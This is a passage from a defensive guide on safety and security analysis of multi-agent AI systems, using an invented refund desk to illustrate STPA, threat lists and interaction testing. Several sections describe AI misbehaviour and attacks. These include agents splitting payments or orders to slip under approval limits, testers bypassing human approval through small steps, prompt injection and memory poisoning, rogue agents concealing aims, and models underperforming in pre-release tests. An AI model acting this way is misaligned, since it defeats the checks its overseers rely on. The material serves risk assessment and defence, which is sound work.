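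FMEA works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components and how each could fail, then traces the effects of each failure on the rest of the system. They usually also rate how severe and likely each failure is, and often how hard it would be to notice. One row for the refund desk might read "payment tool; does not confirm a payment; planning agent orders it again; customer receives the money twice".

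Fault tree analysis and FMEA would probably both find the double payment, and each has an advantage over STPA for this kind of scenario. A fault tree can give a frequency if the analyst knows the failure rates, and an FMEA gives a thorough list of breakdowns.

The chair scenario is harder to find with FMEA or a fault tree. An analyst using FMEA would ask how the reading agent could fail, but the agent filled in every field correctly, so this question does not lead to the missing field. An analyst who treated the form as a component, with "omits a relevant fact" as a way of failing, might find it. A fault tree could show the whole scenario as an AND of four ordinary facts: the courier has replaced some items, the form omits this, the planning agent pays item by item, and each payment is below the limit. But an analyst who asks at every branch what could have failed is unlikely to include these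 facts, because in each case things went to plan.

Fault trees can represent some interactions, since an AND gate is designed to join several causes, but analysts are likely to miss combinations in which nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for their own study partly because such methods miss hazards that arise from interactions, which overstates the problem a little.

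| Method | Starts from | Double payment | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Finds it | Can represent it, but is unlikely to lead the analyst to it |
| FMEA | Each component and the ways it can fail | Finds it | Misses it, unless the analyst counts the form's design as a failure |
| STPA | Losses and a map of control | Finds it | Finds it, if the assessor asks what the planning agent needs to know |

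This comparison concerns the logic of the methods. How much assessors find with each in practice is a separate question.

### What changes when the controller has learned its job

Suppose the shop also adds a field for replacements, and the reading agent fills it in correctly. The planning agent might still overpay, because its training data contains months of approved claims in which the desk paid for every damaged item, and the precedents in its memory follow the same pattern. The problem is now a bad decision rather than bad information, so the assessor has to explain why a controller with the right facts would give the wrong order.

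An assessor can look up ordinary software's decision rule in a specification, and a person can describe how they decide, though not always accurately. The planning agent's process model is somewhere in the numerical settings of a neural network, and no document describes it. The assessor can still experiment, for example by submitting the same claim with none, one, two and three of the chairs replaced. If the planning agent orders the same payments each time, it is not using the new field. This shows the fault in the decision but does not explain it. The check on order totals holds the excess payments whether or not the fault is explained, which is another reason to put the requirement on the outcome.

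Rismani and colleagues developed a version of STPA for AI called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its main addition to step four is a group of scenarios in which a system's abilities change, through retraining, updates or wider use, faster than the safeguards around it. The older diagram that Thomas reproduces already includes changes over time and faulty adaptation among the causes to check, so their claim that this group is unique to AI is too strong. AI systems differ in how quickly they change. An aircraft's brake computer may keep the same software for years, while the refund desk gets a new planning agent every week.

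Most of the other causes in their three cases would be familiar to a safety engineer. Teams that built models had no feedback loop with the teams that had collected the data, and users misunderstood what the system could do. In the sepsis case, an audit of the warning model alone could find acceptable accuracy but miss that a doctor misread its alerts or trusted them too much. Doctors could also learn to ignore the alerts if there were too many. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and none involved AI agents. PHASE is a reasonable starting point for the refund desk, but nobody has shown that it is complete for such a system.

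### Prompts for causes specific to AI

An assessor who knows refunds but not AI may not think of the ways a model can surprise its supervisors. Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of prompts to help, arranged by the parts of the control loop. They assume that people control a process that includes the AI, as the managers control the planning agent at the refund desk. The table below paraphrases some of their prompts and adds invented examples.

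| Part of the loop | Causes to consider | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| How people decide | Safety rules are missing or out of date; people relax them after a quiet period; people depend on the AI too much to stop it; people react too slowly | Managers learn of the overpayments but keep the planning agent running, because the approver could not decide 2,000 claims a day |
| What people believe about the AI | They mistake its goals; they overestimate or underestimate its abilities; they do not notice that conditions have changed | Managers believe that small payments carry little risk |
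| How the AI behaves | It pursues only some of its intended goals, or ranks them differently, and disregards instructions that do not fit | The planning agent settles claims quickly and disregards an instruction to query unclear ones |
| Commands and feedback | Corrections arrive late; reports are wrong or incomplete | A corrected refund rule waits for the next weekly retraining |

If managers underestimate the planning agent, they set safeguards too weak for what it can do, and if they overestimate it, they give it claims it cannot handle. Barrett and colleagues note that people may underestimate a model even after testing it, because new abilities can emerge and a model may perform below its real ability in pre-release tests.

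They tried the prompts on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for a bombing. Human controllers choose terms that should trigger a flag, and they check samples of flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent learns patterns that predict plots better than the chosen terms do and starts to rely on them. The controllers notice that it has passed over chats containing the terms, so they correct it, and detection gets worse. Their sample accurately showed whether the agent followed the terms, but they needed to know whether it found the plots. Before correcting the agent, they could have compared its flags with the information about plots that they receive from other sources.

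In another scenario, the controllers add one term to the agent's instructions and cannot predict how this will change the way it judges other chats. In a third, testing and approval delay an update while the plotters adopt new code words.

Barrett and colleagues report that the prompts were easy to use and that many applied. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the prompts and the example and did not repeat the analysis without the prompts. The scenarios are still specific enough to be useful. A mistake much like the agency's could happen at the refund desk, where an engineer might test a new version of the planning agent against past approvals and "correct" it for refusing to pay for replaced chairs.

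### Finding causes by experiment

Some controllers trained by reinforcement learning are even harder to analyse on paper. They learn by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for good results. A drone trained this way turns sensor readings directly into movements. It has no separate navigator or obstacle detector to draw on a map, and it makes too many movements to check each one against the four types.

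In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the drone's mission into phases and treating each phase as if it were a control action. They trained a simulated delivery drone on the whole task, then tested it separately on take-off and navigation, on avoiding obstacles, and on landing. They identified four unsafe versions of avoiding obstacles: the drone does not swerve when it approaches an obstacle, swerves when nothing is there, swerves too late, or swerves too little to keep a safe distance.

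They looked for causes by changing the conditions and observing when the drone failed. The method allows for noisy sensors, slow motors, fog and wind, but their published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees. With a single tree, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres a second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. They attributed most of the failures to swerving by the wrong amount.

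Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second, as long as the obstacles resembled those in training. They had required the drone to stay at least 25 centimetres from any obstacle, but it came closer than that even in still air with one tree. The success rate does not show this because a near miss counts as a success. Each test condition shown in detail also had only 20 flights. A drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 flights without a failure.

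The researchers proposed further training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these worked. They acknowledge that their method finds conditions associated with failure but cannot fully explain the network's decisions. "The drone swerves too little in a 9 m/s wind" is therefore only part of a loss scenario. It is enough to set an operating limit, but an engineer who retrains the drone has to repeat the tests to find out whether the cause is gone.

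### Safeguards that fall behind the model

Carlucci and colleagues applied steps three and four to the coding agents that a generic AI developer uses internally. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do or how independently it works. They derived three constraints from it. The safeguards must match the model at all times. If they fall behind, the developer must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If harm has already occurred, the developer must halt the model, audit what it did, and keep it halted until tests show that the safeguards are adequate.

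One unsafe control action they linked to this hazard is that the safety team stops a running copy of the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. Their scenarios for stopping an agent cover all four places in the control loop. The team may see the need to act but have to wait for an approval procedure. The warning may be stuck in a queue or buried among routine data. The order to stop may have to go through another controller, who is slow to pass it on. Or the order may work, but only after automated systems have picked up the harmful output and spread it. None of these scenarios requires a component to fail. Stopping a healthy agent by mistake may also make staff hesitate the next time.

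Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions, then used a language model to help write about 250 loss scenarios for them. They checked the scenarios but found them too specific to work with, so they had the model group them into about 30 general ones. They warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they treat the results as candidates.

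They had no operational data to confirm that any of this happens in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute provides a real example of the mismatch between safeguards and abilities, since it was slow to reconsider open internet access as the models it tested improved.

The refund desk could develop the same mismatch in any week. The £500 limit works as intended only if the refund for an expensive item reaches the payment tool as one payment. Suppose a retrained planning agent starts refunding an £800 table in two parts, £450 for the top and £350 for the legs. Both payments pass the check on order totals because the shop owes £800. But each is under £500, so the approver no longer reads the letters about the most expensive items, even though nobody has changed the limit or the planning agent's permissions.

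The matching requirement is that every claim for an item above £500 reaches the approver, whichever version of the planning agent is running. An engineer can test this before each new version goes live by submitting a fixed set of such claims and counting how many arrive. If the engineer skips the test and the shop later needs half an hour to halt the planning agent, the desk will decide another 100 claims worth about £12,000 in the meantime.

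## Add an attacker to the analysis

So far, the refund desk has overpaid only by accident, but a dishonest customer could cause the same loss on purpose. If the form's omissions and the split payments are unrelated and each affects 2% of claims, they coincide less than once a day and, at £900 a time, cost the shop about £720 a day on average. But if twenty people learn that the desk pays for items the courier has already replaced, and each makes sure that both conditions hold for one claim a day, the combination is no longer rare and the daily loss rises by £18,000.

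Past records are a poor guide for the same reason. A year without such a loss may mean only that nobody was looking for the flaw, and the rate of losses can jump as soon as someone describes it online. The assessor therefore has to ask who would gain from each dangerous interaction, what resources they would need to cause it, and whether they could repeat it.

An attacker can also defeat safeguards that would have stopped the accident. The letter about the scratched chairs mentioned the two replacements, which a dishonest customer would leave out. Sending every large order to the approver would then achieve little, because the approver's only evidence would come from the attacker. The courier's records would still show the replacements.

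### Start from the losses

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, in *Systems thinking for safety and security* to shift attention from threats to the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state. It follows the same steps as STPA, but its loss scenarios also include deliberate causes. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, mention prompts for identifying these scenarios, such as tampered feedback and a deliberately congested feedback path.

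Adding an attacker often barely changes the analysis. The desk refunded the kettle twice because a confirmation was lost. An attacker could block that confirmation deliberately, but the limit of one refund per item prevents the overpayment in both cases.

The check on order totals needs more thought because it relies on the courier's replacement records. To cover attacks as well as accidents, the assessor has to ask who can change those records, not only how often they are wrong. Records that are right 99.9% of the time offer little protection if an attacker can choose which one is wrong.

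### Start from known threats

Security teams more often start from a list of things attackers do. One of the best known is STRIDE, which *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that Microsoft's product teams use during design. Its six categories, which overlap a good deal, are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining authority one should not have). According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*, each category has its own set of remedies, so a team that has classified a threat should know how to deal with it.

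STRIDE can cover some interactions. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) describes one variant that examines each component alone and another that examines pairs of interacting components. Checking pairs could still miss the loss on the chairs, which involved more than two components.

An attack tree starts from one goal of the attacker and branches into ways of achieving it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, joins the steps with ANDs and ORs, as in a fault tree. The analyst can give each step a cost. An AND costs the sum of its steps, and an OR costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose. With invented costs, a tree for the refund desk might look like this:

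- Obtain money the shop does not owe: £350
  - Bribe the approver: £5,000
  - Break into the payment tool: £20,000
  - Exploit a gap in the form: £350
    - Find out what the form leaves out: £300
    - Make a claim that depends on the gap: £50

Suppose the shop adds the check on order totals, and an attacker must spend £8,000 altering the courier's records to get round it. Exploiting the form now costs £8,350, but the cheapest attack is to bribe an approver to release held payments, which costs only £5,000. The tree also depends on who is attacking. Schneier notes that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't try bribery.

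*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the software security organisation OWASP's list of ten major risks for AI agents. The table adds an invented example of each.

| Risk | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a claim changes what the planning agent is trying to do |
| Tool misuse | The planning agent uses its normal access to the payment tool in a harmful way |
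| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone with leaked credentials acts as the planning agent |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool from an outside supplier contains harmful instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | Text in a claim leads an agent to run a program |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false precedent changes later decisions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a message from the reading agent |
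| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads from the form to the payments and the retraining |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation leads the approver to accept a bad payment |
| Rogue agents | The planning agent pursues aims of its own and conceals this |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The other four include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, which are among the risks most closely related to component interaction.

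### What each starting point misses

STPA-Sec and threat lists such as STRIDE can each fill gaps in the other. Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, applied three methods to the same model of a ship, including the water tanks that keep it balanced. With STPA-Sec, they found 17 unsafe control actions, such as a compromised engine controller pumping in the wrong amount of water, but not how someone could compromise the controller. STRIDE was good at listing ways to do that but did not cover accidents. Sahay and colleagues suggest using STRIDE's threats as an input to STPA-Sec. None of the three methods considered how skilled the attacker was or how easy each component was to attack. An attack tree can help with both.

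STPA-Sec can also overlook data that doesn't affect control. Torkildson and colleagues used it on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship, then tried five other techniques. A data flow diagram, which shows where information enters, moves and is stored, revealed five more threats, mostly involving unencrypted data. Descriptions of how people might misuse the ship's functions revealed two, and an attack tree and a business process diagram revealed one each. The fifth technique, a diagram of social dependencies, revealed none. These are small numbers from a single boat, and any second analysis might have found some of the same threats. Still, STPA's focus on control loops is a convincing explanation for the missed threats. A customer's address in the refund desk's memory may never affect a payment, so an assessor who looked only at control could miss a way for it to leak.

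The two starting points are closer in practice than this suggests. Microsoft now advises teams that model threats to AI systems to start with what they want to protect, including users' safety and trust. There is some evidence that this focus helps. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* compared ordinary STRIDE with a version that concentrates on the critical parts of a design. In two industrial case studies, people found the same number of threats in the same time with both versions, but found twice as many high-priority threats with the focused one.

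Even a team that starts from losses can miss many attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about AI-controlled drones that guard a base under one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks. The attackers had incomplete knowledge of the design and used an adapted version of the method. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attackers' 21 attacks. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

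In one successful attack, the attackers created ambiguous signs of activity to draw a drone away from the real threat. The drone investigated the signs, as its designers had intended. Both teams had listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put leaked information first. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. This may be true, but neither team used another method, so we cannot tell from the exercise whether STRIDE would have done better. The exercise does support asking a separate team to attack the finished analysis.

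### Trace the attack through the system

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a path from the attacker's position, through one or more interfaces between agents, to a failure of the whole system. The assessor can use this framework, built from 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, to trace how an attack gets from one agent to another, which a list of threats does not show.

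The attacker may control content or services outside the system, use the system as an ordinary user, control one or more of its agents, or control something the agents share, such as a memory or a coordinator. A dishonest customer of the refund desk attacks as an ordinary user.

Yang and colleagues sort the failures into seven kinds, and one attack can cause several.

| What fails | What happens |
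|---|---|
| Containment | The attacker's influence spreads beyond the place where it entered |
| Independence | Agents that should provide separate evidence come to depend on one another |
| Collective decisions | The attacker changes the result of a vote or another group decision |
| Goals | Interaction diverts the system from an objective it was supposed to keep to |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches someone who should not have it |
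| Authorisation | Instructions or authority pass between agents and have effects beyond their original purpose |
| Availability | An attack through shared resources degrades the service for other participants |

The next table follows a dishonest claim for the three chairs through the six interfaces, assuming the shop has not yet added the check on order totals.

| Interface | What happens | Why it looks acceptable | How the shop could break the path |
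|---|---|---|---|
| Admission: what may enter the system | The customer claims for three chairs and conceals two replacements | The customer bought the chairs, and they arrived damaged | Compare the claim with the courier's records |
| Message transfer | The reading agent sends its form to the planning agent | Every field matches the claim | Add the courier's information to the form |
| Authority transfer and action | The planning agent orders three payments of £450, and the payment tool sends them | Each payment follows the refund rule and is below £500 | Hold any payment that exceeds what the shop owes on the order |
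| State propagation: what persists and affects later work | The memory stores the decision, and the retraining process learns from it | The desk approved the claim | Store and learn from checked decisions only |
| Collective commitment | Nothing, because the desk does not decide by vote | – | – |
| Detection and intervention | Nobody alerts the approver | No single payment needs approval | Alert someone when several payments go out on one order |

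The path ends in two failures. Authorisation fails because the planning agent has in effect used the approver's authority. Containment also fails, because the false precedent can lead the desk to overpay honest customers.

Researchers have shown that a similar path works against real AI agents. In Yang and colleagues' main example, text from outside the system passes through honest agents to one that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid to the agent that handles it.

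### Why checking one exchange is not enough

If the shop adds a monitor that inspects each message between components in isolation, the monitor can't distinguish the false claim from an honest one, however intelligent it is. The planning agent sends the same message, "pay £450 for one scratched chair", whether the courier has replaced two chairs or none. Letting the payment through would allow the dishonest claim, and blocking it would also block honest customers. The monitor also needs information about the other payments on the order and what the courier has replaced.

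Attackers already exploit this. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) covers a year of attacks by the company's testers on deployed AI agents. The failure they exploited most consistently was that human approval could be bypassed. Some testers wore people down with approval requests, while others reached a harmful result through small steps, none of which clearly needed review. Detecting the gradual attacks required analysing the whole session, which most of the systems did not do. Microsoft recommends, among other things, basing each approval request on the actions the agent will take rather than on the agent's own description, which may be misleading.

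Yang and colleagues note that a monitor with a view of the whole system may have to rely on less detailed records than one that watches a single agent closely. A system-wide monitor also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place. At the refund desk, a monitor that stored every letter, form and payment would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted customers' personal details.

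### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path each one targets, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it assumes is trustworthy and how the system recovers if prevention fails. Here are the answers for the refund desk's check on order totals.

| Question | Answer for the check on order totals |
|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | Any path on which the payment tool pays more than the shop owes; it does nothing about leaks |
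| What can it observe? | Payments on the order, sales records and the courier's records |
| When can it intervene? | Before the money leaves |
| What does it trust? | That both sets of records are correct and that all refunds go through the payment tool |
| How does the system recover? | The check does not help; a bad decision may already be in the memory |

The answer about trust exposes another route to the same loss. A customer who has received a refund from the desk might also ask their bank to reverse the original card payment. That money never passes through the payment tool, so the check cannot stop it. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step does not stop an attacker who can reach the same result another way.

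Recovery is easy to neglect, and Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate it less directly than prevention and containment. Suppose a false precedent stays in the memory for a week and the planning agent consults it on 1% of claims. That is 20 claims a day, or 140 decisions to recheck by the end of the week. Some of those decisions will have become precedents, and the retraining process may have used all of them. Blocking the dishonest customer's account would undo none of this. The shop needs a record of which precedents influenced each decision, and an earlier version of the planning agent to restore.

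### When agents and permissions change

The framework is a good way to organise a search, but its evidence is uneven. Yang and colleagues found plenty of work on how attacks spread between agents, but little on attacks that divert a system's goals or exhaust shared resources. They assembled their longest chains of failures from several papers, and no single study demonstrates a complete chain. Tracing a path shows only where the harm travelled, so proving that interaction caused it requires a separate comparison.

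A more serious limitation is that many studies keep the agents and their permissions the same throughout a run. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 used a fixed set of agents, and the other two let agents create new agents only to a limited extent. Deployed systems may add agents, redirect messages, and grant or withdraw permissions as they run.

This can invalidate a guarantee without any new kind of attack. Some methods let a group reach a sound decision even if some members lie. A classical condition for this is that *f*, the number of dishonest members, must be less than a third of *n*, the total:

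f < n/3

A group of seven can tolerate two dishonest members, since two is less than a third of seven (2.33). If the attacker gets one more agent admitted, three of the eight members are dishonest. That is above the new limit of 2.67, so the guarantee no longer holds. A study with a fixed group of seven would not reveal this, because the result depends on who can join.

The refund desk has no votes, but it could have the same problem. If the shop let the planning agent create helpers on busy days, each helper might inherit access to the payment tool. An attacker who had misled the planning agent could then gain several agents that can order payments. Creating a helper and granting it access are both control actions, so the assessor should add them to the map and check them like any other.

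## Test combinations as well as parts

Even when several of the refund desk's components are involved in an overpayment, the planning agent might have made the same mistake alone. To find out whether the overpayment depends on the components' interaction, the assessor has to change how they are connected and see whether the failure changes too.

### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. These roles also apply to failures without an attacker. The table lists the roles in paraphrase, with invented examples.

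| Role | What happens if a tester removes the link | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | The planning agent misapplies a refund rule, whoever reads the claim |
| Amplified | The failure becomes rarer or does less harm | A forged document occasionally fools the planning agent, and fools it more often when it sees only the form |
| Created by combination | The failure disappears | The desk refunds chairs that the courier has already replaced |
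| Definable only for a group | The question stops making sense | Two planning agents that should judge separately rely on the same form |

A tester can tell the first three roles apart by running the system with and without the link, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the failure rates. The result affects the repair, because changing the link will not fix a failure that the planning agent would produce alone.

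The last role needs a different comparison. If the shop required two planning agents to agree, removing one would leave the tester unable to check whether the two were independent. The tester should keep both agents and vary whether they read the same document. In some runs both read the form, and in others one reads the form and the other reads the customer's letter. The tester then counts how often both approve the same bad claim.

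### Remove the link and run the system again

A link is hard to remove without changing anything else. For example, replacing a team with a single agent also changes the instructions, the amount each model has to read and the number of attempts it gets. Shen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by giving their single agent the same model and a list of the team's roles, and Wang and Mannby did so by adding a reader as strong as the main agent.

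In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) isolated the effect of a single message. In each test, one or more agents recommended an action and another agent, the executor, chose what to do. Zhu saved the recommendation and ran the executor three ways: with the recommendation, with no message, and with a neutral message in the same format. The neutral message showed the effect of receiving any message at all. Zhu carried out each chosen action in two versions of a simulated workplace that differed in one fact, such as whether someone had approved the operation. A program checked the result, so no AI model had to judge it.

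The table gives the results for teams of four agents on 48 tasks, averaged over four models.

| Message to the executor | Broke the rules when a requirement was unmet | Completed the task when the requirement was met |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommendation | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral message | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| None | 1.0% | 55.9% |

The recommendation's content therefore added about 16 percentage points to the rate of violations. But executors without it also did much less of the legitimate work, which partly explains why they looked so safe. In 12 other tasks, the message was the executor's only source of instructions for looking up a fact it needed. Including the message raised the share of these tasks completed safely from 14.6% to 88.7%. So a tester at the refund desk should count valid refunds that go unpaid as well as wrongful payments.

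A follow-up suggests that the link could increase or reduce rule-breaking, depending on the message passed through it. When the message recommended checking the requirement first, none of 713 executors broke the rules, compared with 39 when the message was neutral. When it recommended acting at once, 218 of 219 broke them, compared with 21 when the message was neutral. Zhu designed this analysis after seeing earlier results and built the tasks to contain these dependencies, so the figures are not estimates of how often such failures happen in practice.

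The same approach helps after a real failure. Reading the logs is quicker, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that several methods define a cause by what would have happened otherwise but never run the alternative. Finding the cause is difficult because the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, as Shah (2026) illustrates with a wrongful refund in *Causal Agent Replay*. On one benchmark, the best AI judges working from logs picked the right step only about 14% of the time. Shah's method changes one step and reruns everything after it.

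One successful rerun proves little, because an agent can do better the second time by chance. In Zhu's repeats, identical input produced a different action in 14 of 192 cases. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (2026) also replays the agent's original action from the same point, runs five continuations of each version, and compares how often they succeed.

### A worked test with forged claims

Suppose some customers of the refund desk enclose forged reports from repair shops that do not exist. The check on order totals cannot stop these claims, because the shop's and courier's records do not show whether an item is broken. The assessor prepares a set of genuine claims and a set with forged reports. The desk processes both sets twice, once with the planning agent reading each claim itself and once with the reading agent filling in the form. These are the invented rates of wrongful payment, which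 include payments of the wrong amount:

| Claims | Planning agent reads | Reading agent reads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Forged | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

The interaction effect is the difference between the two differences:

(6% − 1%) − (1% − 1%) = 5 percentage points

A tester who used only genuine claims would have found no problem with the reading agent. Testing the reading agent alone would also have missed the problem if it copied every field correctly, because the form has no field for signs of forgery. If the rates for genuine claims had also been 1% and 6%, the interaction effect would have been zero, and the reading agent would have been causing errors on all claims. Adding the reading agent amplifies an existing failure, since the planning agent also pays 1% of forged claims when it reads them itself. The assessor could add runs in which the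 planning agent's own model fills in the form, to learn whether the form or the weaker reader is responsible.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the assessor wants to detect. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, a standard formula gives the runs needed in each arm, meaning each version of the test:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

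The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 1% and 6%, n = (0.509 + 0.216)² / 0.05², or about 211 runs per arm. On average, that many runs would produce about 2 wrongful payments in one arm and 13 in the other.

That number is enough to compare the two rates for forged claims. Estimating the interaction effect takes more runs, about 271 per arm or 1,084 in total, because the uncertainty in all four rates adds up. At one claim every 18 seconds, the desk would take about five and a half hours to complete them.

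The claims must also differ from one another. If the assessor runs 21 claims ten times each, and results for the same claim correlate at 0.5, the 210 runs provide only about as much information as 38 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges. Zhu's figures for tasks that needed the message have this weakness, because the 240 comparisons came from only 12 tasks.

Seeing no failures is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A perfect record over 300 runs is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 20 wrongful payments a day on 2,000 ordinary daily claims.

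It also makes "amplified" and "created by combination" hard to tell apart. If the planning agent alone wrongly pays 1% of forged claims, there is a 12% chance that 211 runs will show no such payment. The assessor would then conclude that the combination created a failure that it had only made more common.

### Choose which combinations to test

The loss scenarios are the first combinations to test, because each one already specifies the conditions that have to coincide. Staff can make them realistic. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked experts in financial services how their organisations use AI, then used a language model to expand the answers into 107 detailed test scenarios. People reviewed the results at each of three stages. The researchers suspect that unrealistic scenarios are one reason AI systems often perform worse in use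 than in the laboratory.

The assessor then looks for combinations that nobody thought of. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most software failures depend on one or two conditions, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six. This makes it reasonable to use a covering array, a compact set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, and so on. In an example from JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), a guide to statistical software, six tests cover all pairs of settings for seven factors with two settings each, while testing every full combination would take 128 tests.

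Five factors with two settings each have 32 full combinations and 40 pairs of settings. The six tests below cover all 40 pairs for the refund desk.

| Test | Who reads the claim | Items on the order | Courier has replaced | Price of each item | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent | One | Nothing | Above £500 | Empty |
| 2 | Reading agent | One | Nothing | Below £500 | Past decisions |
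| 3 | Reading agent | Several | Nothing | Above £500 | Past decisions |
| 4 | Reading agent | Several | At least one | Above £500 | Empty |
| 5 | Planning agent | Several | At least one | Below £500 | Empty |
| 6 | Planning agent | One | At least one | Below £500 | Past decisions |

The original desk, without the check on order totals, could pass all six tests and still overpay for the chairs. That failure requires three settings at once: the reading agent fills in the form, the courier has replaced something, and each item costs less than £500. Test 4 has the first two, but the high price sends the letter to the approver. In tests 5 and 6, the planning agent itself reads about the replacement. Ten tests would be enough to cover every group of three settings, including this one. NIST also warns that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends covering groups of four to six for very strong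 assurance.

AI agents complicate this method. According to JMP, covering arrays suit systems that give the same result every time, where repeating a test is a waste. An agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time, so each test needs repeating. Running each of the six tests 300 times takes 1,800 runs, or nine hours at the desk's normal pace.

NIST's finding also comes from conventional software. The closest evidence for agents is from *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, memory, planning, structured reasoning and self-reflection. In the main set of results, adding up the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot test every combination. But some components that lowered the score in one combination raised it in another. Liu also measured how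 well fairly old models answered questions, so the results may not carry over to newer models or other tasks. A formula that predicts average scores may still miss a rare and serious failure.

Changing one factor at a time takes fewer tests but can miss interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that testing two components separately will not reveal a benefit that appears only when they are combined. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) examined two scientific agents that complied with harmful requests more often than their underlying models did. Most of the problem remained after selected components were switched off, and the tests did not identify which components caused it.

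Any remaining effort should go to the links that carry authority or lasting memory, because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. At the refund desk, these are the orders to the payment tool, the precedents and the retraining. To test memory, the assessor submits a forged claim, lets the desk store its decision, and then submits similar claims for which the shop owes nothing. For comparison, a second copy of the desk receives only the later claims. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* describes a related comparison, in which agents do the same tasks but see either only their own notes or the full shared history. The assessor must reset the memory between sequences of claims, or one test will affect the next.

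*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for when agent tests are sufficient, and suggests measuring how many patterns of tool use, memory states and delegation structures the tests cover. Until such a standard exists, the assessor should at least list the untested combinations.

### Use a simulation, a staged copy or live claims

The assessor also has to decide how realistic the test should be. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends moving in stages from simulation to isolated tests, a limited pilot and then monitored use, and investigating any stage whose results conflict with those of the previous stage.

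| Setting | Useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with invented customers and payments | Many runs, long sequences and deliberate breakdowns | Whatever the simulation simplifies |
| Staged copy, with the real software and copied records but no real payments | Actual permissions, delays and data formats | How customers and staff respond to the desk |
| Limited live use, with extra human checks | Real claims and working conditions | Rare failures, and problems that the extra checks hide |

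Live use is a poor way to find rare failures. If the shop let the desk decide 20 real claims a day, reaching 300 claims would take 15 days, and the desk would have retrained twice by then. Simulation is faster, but repeatedly simulating ordinary conditions is also inefficient. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* advises testers to look for rare failures by deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as a broken tool or a malfunctioning agent.

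Some failures also take time to develop. In one of the paper's invented examples, an agent that manages stock and an agent that manages cash keep reacting to each other. The cash agent eventually requires approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. A test that stopped after the first few orders would miss this.

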